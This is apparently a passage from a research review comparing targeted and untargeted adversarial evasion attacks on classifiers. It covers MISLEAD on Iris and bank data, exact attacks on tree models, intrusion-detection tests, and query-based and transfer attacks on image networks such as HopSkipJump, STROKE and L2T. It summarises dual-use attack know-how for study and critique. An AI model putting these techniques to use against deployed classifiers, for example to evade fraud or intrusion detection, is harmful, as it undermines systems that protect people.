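The pattern follows from where classifiers place the boundaries between species. In *Using Iris*, Williams fits a decision tree to all 150 flowers with a standard R program. The tree labels a flower setosa if its petals are shorter than 2.45 cm. It labels the rest versicolor if their petals are narrower than 1.75 cm, and virginica otherwise. These two cuts classify 144 of the 150 flowers correctly.

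The program's output also lists alternative cuts. A petal width of 0.8 cm separates setosa exactly as well as a petal length of 2.45 cm, and a petal length of 4.75 cm separates the other two species almost as well as a petal width of 1.75 cm. A larger tree in the scikit-learn files that Debian distributes also uses the 2.45 cm and 1.75 cm cuts, then adds a petal length cut at 4.95 cm.

The change an average flower needs is the difference between the cut and the average measurement, divided by the feature's range. For a setosa to pass as versicolor, that is (2.45 − 1.46) / 5.9, or 0.17. The next table lists this change for all six conversions. Where the entry for petal length is an interval, its two ends correspond to the cuts at 4.75 and 4.95 cm.

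| From | To | Change in petal length | Change in petal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | Versicolor | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Virginica | Versicolor | 0.10–0.14 | 0.12 |
| Versicolor | Setosa | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Virginica | Setosa | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Versicolor | Virginica | 0.08–0.12 | 0.18 |
| Setosa | Virginica | 0.56–0.59 | 0.63 |

Each column shows the budget needed if the model separated the two species by that feature alone. Versicolor is close to both other species, so a budget of about 0.2 is enough to get an average flower of either one classified as versicolor. The other two targets are each close to one species and far from the other. A setosa prediction takes a budget of 0.2 to 0.3 for versicolors but about 0.5 for virginicas. A virginica prediction takes at most 0.2 for versicolors but about 0.6 for setosas.

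This explains why success for setosa keeps rising until a budget of 0.6, and why success for virginica against the tree-based models doesn't change between 0.3 and 0.5 and then jumps at 0.6, when the first setosas come within reach.

Averages hide the spread within each species, so the next table uses the same calculation for each flower that Williams's two cuts classify correctly. Both petal measurements can change by up to ε. The table compares the resulting success rates with those that Khazanchi and colleagues report for their decision tree.

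| Budget | Setosa: calculated | Reported | Versicolor: calculated | Reported | Virginica: calculated | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 31% | 97% | 96% | 42% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 59% |

Two cuts on petal size reproduce the versicolor figures almost exactly and the setosa figures fairly well. They also confirm that the columns show target species. Every setosa in the data is within 0.25 of the 2.45 cm cut, so if the columns showed starting species, the tree's rate for setosa at a budget of 0.3 should be close to 100%, but the paper reports 31%.

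The fit is worse with virginica as the target. MISLEAD succeeded on only 29% of flowers at budgets that should have been enough for about half, including nearly all the versicolors, so it probably missed some versicolors. One possible cause is that MISLEAD skips features already in the desired category. If a versicolor's petals already count as "high" but fall slightly short of the tree's cut, MISLEAD doesn't change them and fails, whatever the budget. The paper's tree may also have used different cuts from Williams's.

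When two cuts separate the training data equally well, the training program chooses between them arbitrarily, and that choice can double the success rate of a targeted attack. In an example in the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.export_text*, the tree separates setosa by petal width at 0.8 cm instead of by petal length. Both trees classify all 150 flowers identically. But at a budget of 0.3, the calculated success rate for setosa is 48% with the width cut and 24% with the length cut, because versicolors are closer to the width cut on the 0-to-1 scale. A similar effect may explain why the hard targets differed between the digit networks.

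Versicolor's position in the middle also explains why many attacks that miss their target class still cause an error. Enlarging the petals of an average setosa by the full budget of 0.5 makes them 4.4 cm by 1.4 cm, close to those of an average versicolor. If the attacker was aiming for virginica, the attack fails even though the flower is misclassified.

### A chosen species against any error

Khazanchi and colleagues also ran an untargeted version of MISLEAD. It made the support vector machine misclassify 53% of the flowers at a budget of 0.2, 86% at 0.3 and all of them at 0.4. At a budget of 0.4, the targeted attack reached setosa 62% of the time and virginica 40%.

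For other classifiers, the paper reports accuracy before and after an attack but not untargeted success. On the RBF support vector machine, accuracy fell from 92% to 12% at a budget of 0.3, so 87% of the correctly classified flowers were now misclassified, almost the same as the reported untargeted rate. The accuracy figures can therefore serve as estimates of untargeted success on XGBoost and logistic regression.

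| Classifier | Budget | Any error | Average over the three targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (RBF) | 0.3 | 87% | 50% | 31% |
| | 0.4 | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| | 0.5 | 100% | 78% | 40% |
| XGBoost | 0.3 | 98% | 53% | 29% |
| | 0.4 | 100% | 55% | 29% |
| | 0.5 | 100% | 66% | 29% |
| Logistic regression | 0.3 | 62% | 28% | 11% |
| | 0.4 | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| | 0.5 | 100% | 76% | 28% |

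At a budget of 0.3, untargeted attacks succeeded about twice as often as targeted attacks on average, and 3 to 6 times as often as attacks targeting the hardest species to reach. The gap is smaller on average because the average includes versicolor, which was nearly as easy to reach as any wrong label. On XGBoost, for example, attacks targeting versicolor succeeded almost as often as untargeted ones, but attacks targeting virginica failed 71% of the time at a budget where untargeted attacks always succeeded.

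Which classifier is more vulnerable also depends on the attacker's aim. At a budget of 0.4, attacks that seek any error succeed 100% of the time against XGBoost and 94% against logistic regression. Attacks that seek a prediction of setosa succeed 37% of the time against XGBoost and 73% against logistic regression. A buyer who compared the models only by untargeted tests would choose logistic regression, which is the wrong choice if the attacker wants setosa.

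### Comparison with gradient attacks

The paper compares MISLEAD with two white-box attacks on the support vector machine: the one-step fast gradient method (FGM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps as Melis and colleagues' attack does. These are the targeted success rates:

| Target | Budget | FGM | PGD | MISLEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 0.2 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
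| | 0.3 | 8% | 6% | 31% |
| | 0.4 | 20% | 10% | 62% |
| Versicolor | 0.2 | 58% | 22% | 35% |
| | 0.3 | 60% | 33% | 86% |
| | 0.4 | 70% | 56% | 100% |
| Virginica | 0.2 | 28% | 25% | 40% |
| | 0.3 | 28% | 31% | 40% |
| | 0.4 | 28% | 33% | 40% |

For untargeted attacks, the rates on the same model were:

| Budget | FGM | PGD | MISLEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 52% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 68% | 86% |
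| 0.4 | 78% | 79% | 100% |

At budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, versicolor is the easiest target for all three attacks, so the main pattern doesn't depend on MISLEAD's table of directions. The gap between targeted and untargeted success varies with the attack. At a budget of 0.4, PGD caused some error 79% of the time and reached a chosen species 33% of the time on average, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio for MISLEAD was 1.5. As with the image attacks, a weaker search makes a chosen target seem harder to reach than it is.

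At a budget of 0.2, FGM's success rate was 58% when the target was versicolor but only 34% when any error counted. The targeted rate covers only the other two species, while the untargeted rate covers all flowers. This explains only part of the gap, since 58% of the other two species is still about 39% of all flowers if the species are equally common. The untargeted run must also have missed some errors that the targeted run produced.

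MISLEAD had the highest success rate in seven of the nine targeted comparisons, though Khazanchi and colleagues write that it "consistently" does better than FGM and PGD. At a budget of 0.2, FGM was well ahead for versicolor, and PGD was ahead by one percentage point for setosa. Khazanchi and colleagues also describe MISLEAD's higher success as "enhanced resilience" and call all three attacks defence methods. This reverses the meaning of the results, because a higher rate means the attack fooled the model more often.

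The gradient attacks were also weak baselines. PGD has full access to the model and should find most of the changes that MISLEAD finds, yet at a budget of 0.4 it got only 10% of flowers classified as setosa, compared with 62% for MISLEAD. It also did worse than the single-step attack for versicolor at every budget, although repeated steps usually help. The step size or number of steps may have been badly chosen, or the gradient may have nearly vanished between the stored examples, as it did in Han and Rubinstein's attacks on similar models.

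The attacks may not have had the same budget. MISLEAD's limit applies to each feature separately, but the paper doesn't state how it measured the size of the gradient attacks' changes. If it used Euclidean length, a budget of 0.4 would have let MISLEAD change both petal measurements by 0.4 each, for a total length of 0.57, while PGD's total had to stay within 0.4. The tables are therefore good evidence that MISLEAD can find changes that these runs of FGM and PGD missed, but weak evidence that it is a better method.

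Khazanchi and colleagues also overstate the novelty of their work. They present the use of feature importance in evasion attacks as new, but *EG-Booster* (2021) had already used explanations of a model's predictions to strengthen such attacks. They themselves cite an earlier attack on tabular data that changes the most important features, and say that theirs differs by keeping the changes small. Searching for the smallest change that works wasn't new either, since Carlini and Wagner had done it for images in 2016. The paper does add targeted success rates, by species and budget, for five common types of classifier, but the researchers say little about them beyond noting that several target classes make the problem more complex.

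### Bank customers: only one wrong answer

Khazanchi and colleagues ran the same attack on a set of 41,188 bank customers, each described by 10 numerical and 10 categorical features. The model sorts the customers into two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. The success rates were as follows.

| Budget | Support vector machine (RBF) | Support vector machine (linear) | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
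|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 95% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

At a budget of 0.3, at least 94% of the attacks on the bank data succeeded on every model. On the Iris data at the same budget, average success rates on the three models in the earlier comparison were 28% to 53% for a chosen species and 62% to 98% for any error. The any-error rates are much closer to the bank results, as one would expect if most of the difficulty on Iris came from having to produce one particular wrong label.

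The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, however, because the bank data also have 20 features, while the Iris data have four. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.3 therefore has many more ways to move a score on the bank data. A fairer test would merge two of the Iris species into one class, retrain the models and attack them again with the same budgets.

The bank success rates also combine attacks in two directions, which may differ in difficulty. About 89% of the customers belong to the larger class, so the overall rate mostly reflects how often the attack moves customers out of that class. Attacks in the other direction could fail much more often without lowering the overall rate much.

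Some of the altered customers may not be possible. The researchers replaced each category with a number and scaled the numbers to run from 0 to 1. A feature with three categories then has the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and a change of 0.2 produces a value that matches no category. An attacker filling in a real form could not enter that value, so the success rates at small budgets may overstate what is possible in practice.

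## What small tabular datasets can and cannot show

The Iris success rates are based on very few flowers. Khazanchi and colleagues don't report how many they attacked, but we can estimate the number from their results. Their accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/50, so the test set probably had 50 flowers. With setosa as the target, the success rates below 100% on four of the five classifiers are 31%, 37%, 62%, 69% and 93% or 94%, which match 5, 6, 10, 11 and 15 flowers out of 16. On the fifth, logistic regression, the rates of 40% and 73% match 6 and 11 out of 15.

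The number of attacked flowers is therefore probably about 16 or 32. A test set of 50 would hold about 33 flowers of the other two species, which favours 32. But with 32 flowers, all those counts would have to be even, which favours 16. Both numbers are inferred from rounded figures.

### Which differences are larger than chance

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate, meaning the rate the attack would have on an unlimited supply of similar flowers. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If the attack succeeds on a share p̂ of n flowers, the interval contains every true rate p for which

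|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 14% to 56% for 5 successes out of 16, and from 18% to 49% for 10 out of 32. The table applies the same formula to MISLEAD's rates on the RBF support vector machine, assuming the same number of flowers for each target.

| Budget | Target | Reported rate | Interval with 16 flowers | Interval with 32 flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
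| 0.3 | Setosa | 31% | 14–56% | 18–49% |
| 0.3 | Versicolor | 86% | 62–96% | 70–94% |
| 0.3 | Virginica | 33% | 15–57% | 19–50% |
| 0.4 | Setosa | 62% | 39–82% | 45–77% |
| 0.4 | Virginica | 40% | 20–64% | 25–57% |
| 0.5 | Setosa | 94% | 72–99% | 80–98% |
| 0.5 | Virginica | 40% | 20–64% | 25–57% |

Versicolor is clearly the easiest target at a budget of 0.3, even with only 16 flowers. Setosa is clearly easier to reach than virginica at 0.5, but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

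Some smaller differences amount to a single flower. At a budget of 0.3, setosa seemed easier to reach than versicolor with logistic regression, at 40% compared with 33%. With 15 flowers, that is 6 successes compared with 5. The paper's two conflicting rates for virginica, 33% and 40%, also differ by one flower if there were 15.

The comparison between classifiers is also weaker than it looked. At a budget of 0.4, the attack reached setosa 37% of the time on XGBoost and 73% on logistic regression. The confidence intervals overlap if each sample had about 16 flowers and barely separate if each had about 32.

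Attacking more flowers would only partly reduce the uncertainty. Even if researchers retrained the model several times and attacked all 100 flowers of the other two species, a success rate of 31% would have an interval of 23% to 41%. The intervals also exclude variation from training, where an arbitrary choice between two equally good cuts can double the success rate for setosa.

### Whether the altered flower is still the same species

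An attack normally counts as fooling a model only if the model's new label is wrong. The definition in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires the model's label to change while an oracle, a perfect judge of the true class, would still give the altered input its original class. Small changes to an image rarely raise doubt about its true class, but changes to an Iris flower's measurements often do.

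At a budget of 0.3, an attack could change a setosa with average petals, 1.5 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, into one with petals 3.2 cm long and 1.0 cm wide. No setosa in the data has petals longer than 1.9 cm, and the shortest versicolor petals are 3.0 cm, so "versicolor" may well be the right label for the new measurements.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a search for the smallest change that alters an image's true class. The method finds a similar training image from another class, aligns the two, and copies over parts of the difference. People then label the result, and the change counts if more than 70% agree on a new label.

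No one can tell a flower's species by looking at four numbers, but we can compare an attack's budget with the budget needed to copy a real flower of another species. A budget of 0.35 is enough to change the average setosa's four measurements to those of a real versicolor in the data (5.7, 2.6, 3.5 and 1.0 cm). Changing them to those of a virginica that Williams's two-cut tree classifies correctly takes 0.65.

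| Starting from an average setosa | Budget to get the label from the tree | Budget to copy a real flower with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Versicolor | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Virginica | 0.63 | 0.65 |

An attacker who accepts any error needs to change the measurements only half as much as it would take to turn them into those of a real versicolor. An attacker who wants "virginica" needs to change them almost enough to match a real virginica. An attack that succeeds with so large a change reveals little about the classifier, because any accurate model would give the same answer. Targeted attacks need larger changes, so they raise more doubt about whether the altered flower still belongs to its original class.

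Whether this matters in practice depends on what the attacker changes. If someone falsifies the record of a flower, the flower is still a setosa, so any other label is wrong. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) review 53 studies and describe two views of edits that change the true class. One view is that the new prediction may then be correct. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application, for example, is a small edit, but it would justify a rejection. Other researchers argue that the threat is real whenever the attacker gets what they want with a possible input, even if its true class has changed. Only six of the 53 studies took steps to preserve the true class.

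The second view makes sense for fraud. But a successful attack of that kind may show that the system accepts numbers it should check, which a more robust classifier wouldn't fix.

### What four measurements and three species leave out

Iris has only four features, so it can't show whether the extra difficulty of reaching a chosen target shrinks as inputs get larger. Each flower also has only two wrong labels, so the hardest target is just the second easiest, and there are no distant targets like those among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

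Iris also has no strict rules connecting its features. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that in financial data, total debt may have to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Other features, such as a date of birth, may be impossible to change. Such rules could make one target class unreachable but not another, so they might change which target is hardest as well as how hard it is. Of the 53 studies, 33 kept some features fixed, 38 enforced valid types or ranges, 28 respected relations between features, and only 13 did all three.

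Dyrmishi and colleagues note that Iris and wine-quality data have no obvious attacker. They regard such datasets as simplified test beds that are useful for controlled experiments but provide weak evidence about real systems.

### Exact answers for small models

On small tabular datasets, researchers can often calculate the smallest successful change instead of searching for it. They can then tell whether an attack failed because no allowed change produces the target class or because the search missed one that does.

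For a linear classifier, an altered flower x' gets the label t, apart from ties, if

f_t(x') ≥ f_k(x') for every other class k.

The conditions and the limits on values are all linear in the measurements, so linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can find the smallest budget that reaches the target. With three species, the attack has to satisfy only two score conditions.

A decision tree is even simpler. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, treat each leaf, or end point, of the tree as a box containing all the inputs that arrive there. To reach a leaf, an attacker must move each feature that lies outside the box's limits to the nearer limit, and the largest of these changes is the budget needed. The smallest budget over all leaves with a wrong label is the exact untargeted distance, and computing it takes time proportional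 to the size of the tree. The paper states the problem for any error, but the same method gives the targeted distance if it considers only leaves with the target label.

In Williams's tree, an average setosa reaches the versicolor box with a change of 0.17 in petal length. Reaching the virginica box also requires a change of 0.63 in petal width, so it takes a budget of 0.63, about 3.7 times the budget needed for any error. The ratio is about 1.75 for an average versicolor and 4.5 for an average virginica. No search is involved, so a weak attack cannot explain these ratios, but a different tree would give different ones.

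The smallest change is harder to find in models that combine many trees, because each tree divides the inputs differently. The problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Chen and colleagues show that it becomes easier when there are few features. A combination of leaves, one from each tree, is possible only if all their boxes overlap, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, they all share a common region. With K trees of at most n leaves and d features, the time grows no faster than (2Kn)^d. For 100 trees with eight leaves each and four features, that limit is still about 6.6 trillion.

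On Iris, a simpler method is to have a computer check every box into which the model divides the inputs. The four features have only 35, 23, 43 and 22 distinct values, so a model that places at most one cut between each pair of neighbouring values creates at most 761,530 boxes.

Much of the work on exact attacks considers only two classes. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an earlier exact method for two-class tree ensembles, and *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives one for sums of single-split trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents a faster search for two classes and says the idea extends to more classes and to chosen targets.

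Small tables also make it possible to plot the boundaries between classes. An Iris example for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software collection of attacks, plots a random forest's predictions and the path of each altered flower. The example uses only the two sepal measurements, stretched to separate the species, and runs only an untargeted attack.

### Other small tables and recent benchmarks

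Few studies report results by target class on datasets other than Iris. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 attacks in the 53 studies they reviewed. Of these attacks, 38 were untargeted only, 14 were targeted only and 9 could be either. Most of the classification studies covered only two-class problems, where targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

*TabAttackBench*, by He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), compares five attacks on 11 datasets, including red and white wine quality, but it treats every dataset as a two-class problem and runs only untargeted attacks. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) test newer models that learn from example rows supplied with each query. One of their datasets contains normal traffic and two families of malicious software, but they merge the families into a single "attack" class. Neither benchmark gives targeted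 results for the classic three-class Wine and Seeds tables.

Experiments with quantum classifiers, which process data as the states of a quantum system, often use small datasets because simulating these classifiers takes a lot of computation. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2020) drops virginica from Iris, leaving two species and only 40 test flowers. *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise* (2023) reports overall accuracy under attack on Iris and several other datasets, which doesn't show how often each wrong label appears.

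*Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) first tests attacks on a two-class classifier for the digits 1 and 9, then uses a classifier trained on 1, 3, 7 and 9 so that targeted and untargeted attacks differ. It reports the targeted results by target digit. An untargeted attack of three small steps cut the four-class classifier's accuracy from about 92% to 24%.

Studies of network intrusion compare targeted and untargeted attacks more directly, but usually with a single target class, harmless traffic. In a multiclass test in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), one tree-based model kept 58% accuracy when the attacker aimed for the harmless class and 32% when any error counted. In many of the extra errors, the model mistook one kind of attack for another, which wouldn't help an intruder trying to pass as harmless.

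Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, give enough detail to separate the results by starting class. They attacked a four-class network traffic model that used two numerical and two categorical features, trying to steer its predictions to class 0, harmless traffic. The table shows the results of Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels, on the 737 records that the model originally put in another class.

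| Original class | Records | Any error, untargeted run | Class 0, untargeted run | Any error, targeted run | Class 0, targeted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 15 | 1 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | 428 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 49 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 737 | 80 (11%) | 59 (8%) | 109 (15%) | 90 (12%) |

For class 2, almost every untargeted error already landed in class 0, so choosing that target made little difference. For class 1, the untargeted run reached class 0 only once, while the targeted run reached it 33 times. The small samples also make the success rates uncertain. For class 3, the attack succeeded on 8 of 49 records, which gives an interval of 9% to 29%.

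The targeted run also caused more errors overall. Silva and colleagues suggest that aiming for class 0 was easier than aiming for any neighbouring class. But a good untargeted attack could have found the same errors, so the difference reflects the attack method. The program corrected invalid records only after the attack finished, and those corrections could undo a success or change the label again.

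Without those corrections, the targeted Boundary Attack succeeded every time, as did HopSkipJump, which also uses only labels. But the altered records were neither realistic nor valid. HopSkipJump, for example, put values as large as 247,739 in fields that can only hold 0 or 1. With the corrections, the success rate fell to 12% for Boundary Attack and 48% for HopSkipJump. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, kept numbers within set ranges and used valid combinations of categories, and it reached class 0 in 85% of attempts. The low rates for the other two attacks therefore don't show that the target was hard to reach with valid records.

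Silva and colleagues also penalize implausibly large changes, which reduces the original 100% success rate to 0.14%. Their formula discounts the success rate according to the size of the typical change, here about 36 times the plausibility limit, so 0.14% is not the share of attacks that produced valid records. The rates measured on valid records are a better guide to what an attacker could do.

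## Attacking a model from outside: queries and transfer

In a black-box attack, getting a chosen label is harder than causing an arbitrary error, whether the attacker queries the model or relies on transfer from a similar one, called a surrogate. An attacker using queries has to find an input that the model assigns to the target class, and every attempt uses queries. For transfer to work, two separately trained models have to give the altered input the same wrong label.

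### Most answers are "not yet"

If the model returns scores, a targeted attacker can tell whether a trial change raised the target class's score, even before the model predicts that class. If it returns only labels, its answers don't show whether a change helped until the first success.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how rare that first success is. They took 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three collections and gave each image a random target class. They then compared each image with a second one and changed every pixel value by the same amount, raising it if it was higher in the second image and lowering it if it was lower. They tried 200 different amounts and checked whether the model gave the target label at any of them.

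| Images | Wrong classes | Second image from a non-target class | Second image from the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 999 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Because the targets were random, we can roughly estimate how many wrong classes a direction passes through by multiplying the rate for non-target images by the number of wrong classes. This gives about 2, 4 and 5. An untargeted attacker can use any of these classes, so almost any direction will probably work. On ImageNet, a targeted attacker would have to try about 190 such directions, on average, to find one that works, and would learn very little from each failure. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.05 bits when "yes" has a 0.5% chance.

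Many label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump, start from a picture from the target class, which is already in the target's region, and move it toward the original while keeping the target label. The attacker doesn't have to search for a starting point in that region, but begins with a very large change and needs many queries to shrink it.

Even when the attacker has pictures of the target class, some image-target pairs are much harder to attack than others. In a further test on ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues tried 200 varied directions per trial, all built from target-class pictures. None worked in 45 of 100 trials, although at least one would almost certainly have worked in each trial if every direction had an independent 10% chance.

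Yuan and colleagues also ran several label-only attacks with random targets. They gave each attack a limit of 5,000 queries and one picture of the target class, though RayS doesn't use the picture. The table shows how often each attack reached its target.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8% | 1% | 6% |
| RayS | 39% | 3% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 52% | 17% | 36% |
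| GuidedRay | 81% | 30% | 40% |

The columns aren't comparable, because the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 51 brightness levels on ImageNet but only about 8 on the other two datasets.

RayS was designed for untargeted attacks and does far better at them. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that RayS made a ResNet-50 misclassify 94% of CIFAR-100 images, with an average of 207 queries. In Yuan and colleagues' test on the same architecture, RayS reached only 3% of its targets. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different limits on how much an image could be changed.

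GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40% to 77% when the attacker had 30 pictures of the target class instead of one. In many of the cases where the attack failed with one picture, a small enough change must therefore have existed, and the attack must have missed it because it started in a poor direction.

### Query counts when scores are visible

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports results for targeted and untargeted attacks on the same networks with the same limits. Its attack draws small coloured rectangles on a photograph and keeps those that lower the probability of the original class or, in a targeted run, raise the probability of the target. The tests used 500 ImageNet photographs, random targets, at most 10,000 queries per photograph and an intended coverage of about 2% of the picture. The paper compares this attack with three others that cover part of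 the image, including Patch-RS from 2022 and IMPACT from 2025. The averages count each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Attack | Any error | Average queries | Chosen target | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | TPA | 57% | 5,091 | 15% | 9,479 |
| | Patch-RS | 94% | 1,408 | 20% | 8,885 |
| | IMPACT | 96% | 1,044 | 58% | 7,148 |
| | STROKE | 98% | 796 | 43% | 7,544 |
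| VGG-16 | IMPACT | 95% | 1,069 | 35% | 8,295 |
| | STROKE | 100% | 176 | 80% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | IMPACT | 95% | 1,157 | 48% | 7,552 |
| | STROKE | 95% | 1,131 | 71% | 5,684 |

These averages understate the difference, because a failed attack might have needed far more than 10,000 queries. In successful attacks alone, STROKE needed about 650 queries for any error and 4,300 for a chosen target on ResNet-50. The figures were 176 and 3,000 on VGG-16, and 680 and 3,900 on ViT-B/16. A chosen target therefore took about 6 to 17 times as many queries, even though the successful targeted attacks were presumably the easier ones.

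The gap between targeted and untargeted success rates also depends on the query limit. When the limit rose from 5,000 to 10,000 queries, STROKE's untargeted success on ResNet-50 went from 97% to 98%, while its targeted success went from 27% to 43% and was still rising at the limit.

The untargeted query counts could probably be lower too. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found that attacks which only lower the true class's score waste queries drifting from one wrong class to another. They instead switch early to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class then has the highest score. For attacks that try random changes, this raised success by up to 27 percentage points, and on ResNet-50 it cut the average number of iterations by up to 43%. It made no difference to attacks whose loss already compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class. STROKE's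 untargeted version only lowers the probability of the original class, so it might benefit from the same change, which would widen the gap in queries between targeted and untargeted attacks.

Some recent attacks need far fewer queries. *Latent Danger Zone* reports 98% untargeted success against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with an average of 2.2 queries, and 64% targeted success against DeiT-Base with about 60. Because the networks differ, these figures don't show how many more queries a targeted attack needs. An attack that uses only about two queries must do most of its computation before it queries the model.

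### Why an error transfers more easily than a label

Suppose that an attacker has full access to model 1 and uses it to turn a picture of a dog into a "wolf". The attacker then sends the altered picture to model 2. These invented scores show what can happen:

| Class | Model 1, before | Model 1, after | Model 2, before | Model 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Wolf | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
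| Cat | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The change damages features that both models use to recognise a dog, so both stop giving that label. But model 2 hardly responds to the features that model 1 associates with wolves, so it predicts "cat", which already had its second-highest score. For the target label to transfer along with the error, the change must raise "wolf" above every other class in a model the attacker can't see.

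A very restrictive test by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, shows the same separation. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, then trained the surrogates on 15 of these and the models under attack on the other 15. The surrogates therefore had no "large vehicle" class to aim at. The attack instead used a stand-in, such as "small vehicle", and made the picture's internal features on the surrogates resemble that class. These are averages over six attacked networks:

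| Wanted label | Stand-in on the surrogates | Any error | Wanted label produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 76% | 65% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 60% | 2% |
| Beetle | Insect | 68% | 32% |
| Beetle | Spider | 46% | 6% |

Replacing "small vehicle" with "boat" cut the error rate by about a fifth, but the model then almost never predicted the label the attacker wanted. These errors came from targeted attacks, so an attack designed to cause any error might have caused more.

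Inkawhich and colleagues chose stand-ins by checking which labels the attacked models gave to ordinary pictures of the surrogates' classes. "Boat" passed this test for "large vehicle", yet attacks that used it almost never produced that label. A strong match between ordinary pictures of two classes therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

### From the first ensembles to current methods

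One early remedy, published by Yanpei Liu and colleagues in 2017, was to attack several surrogates at once by averaging their predicted probabilities. A change that fools several models should depend less on the quirks of any one of them. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) retested this method alongside many later ones, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16 brightness levels. They used 1,000 photographs with assigned target labels from a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, which ran separate tracks for targeted and untargeted attacks.

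Against four transformers, a newer type of network than the surrogates, the original ensemble method caused an error on 54% of pictures on average but produced the chosen label on only 0.6%. A later ensemble method, MBA, raised the error rate to 71% and the rate of chosen labels to 41%.

Most of the benchmark uses a single surrogate, a ResNet-50. The next table shows results averaged over the seven other undefended networks. The first six methods were designed for untargeted attacks, and the last three for targeted ones.

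| Method | Any error | Chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| BFA | 81% | 4% |
| STM | 79% | 15% |
| OPS | 96% | 24% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| L2T | 85% | 78% |
| Logit attack | – | 15% |
| CFM | – | 48% |
| Everywhere | – | 54% |

BSR and L2T caused errors at almost the same rate, but L2T produced the chosen label nearly three times as often. BFA, which suppresses the features the surrogate relies on, caused an error four times out of five but almost never produced the chosen label. A method's untargeted transfer rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it can steer a prediction to a chosen class.

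The logit attack, which Zhao, Liu and Larson published in 2021, raises the target's logit directly and runs for about 300 steps. The gradient of cross-entropy fades once the surrogate is confident in the target, but the logit's gradient doesn't, so further steps can keep adding features of the target. This matters for transfer because the attacked model's boundary may be farther away than the surrogate's. But in Wang and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded on only 57% of pictures even against its own surrogate. The settings may not have suited the attack, so the 15% figure may be too low.

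L2T, the best method in the table, learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. A change that still works after many transformations is less likely to depend on details specific to the surrogate. CFM does something similar inside the network by mixing in features from unrelated images. Wang and colleagues conclude that transformation methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than untargeted ones, and they name Everywhere as the best. But in their own results, L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beats Everywhere on all seven networks.

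### Hard targets and helpful starting classes

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, the study in which "road" was a much harder target than "bicycle", presents UnivIntruder, an attack that needs neither queries nor the attacked model's training data. UnivIntruder builds one noise pattern per target and adds it to every picture. It builds the pattern using CLIP, the list of class names and a public set of pictures from other sources. The pattern moves pictures in the direction that CLIP associates with the target's name and away from the other names. By default, the noise can change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels.

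The success rates on CIFAR-100 cover seven families of network:

| Network | Bicycle | Cup | Motorcycle | Road | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 95% | 65% | 82% | 15% | 87% |
| VGG | 91% | 76% | 87% | 27% | 81% |
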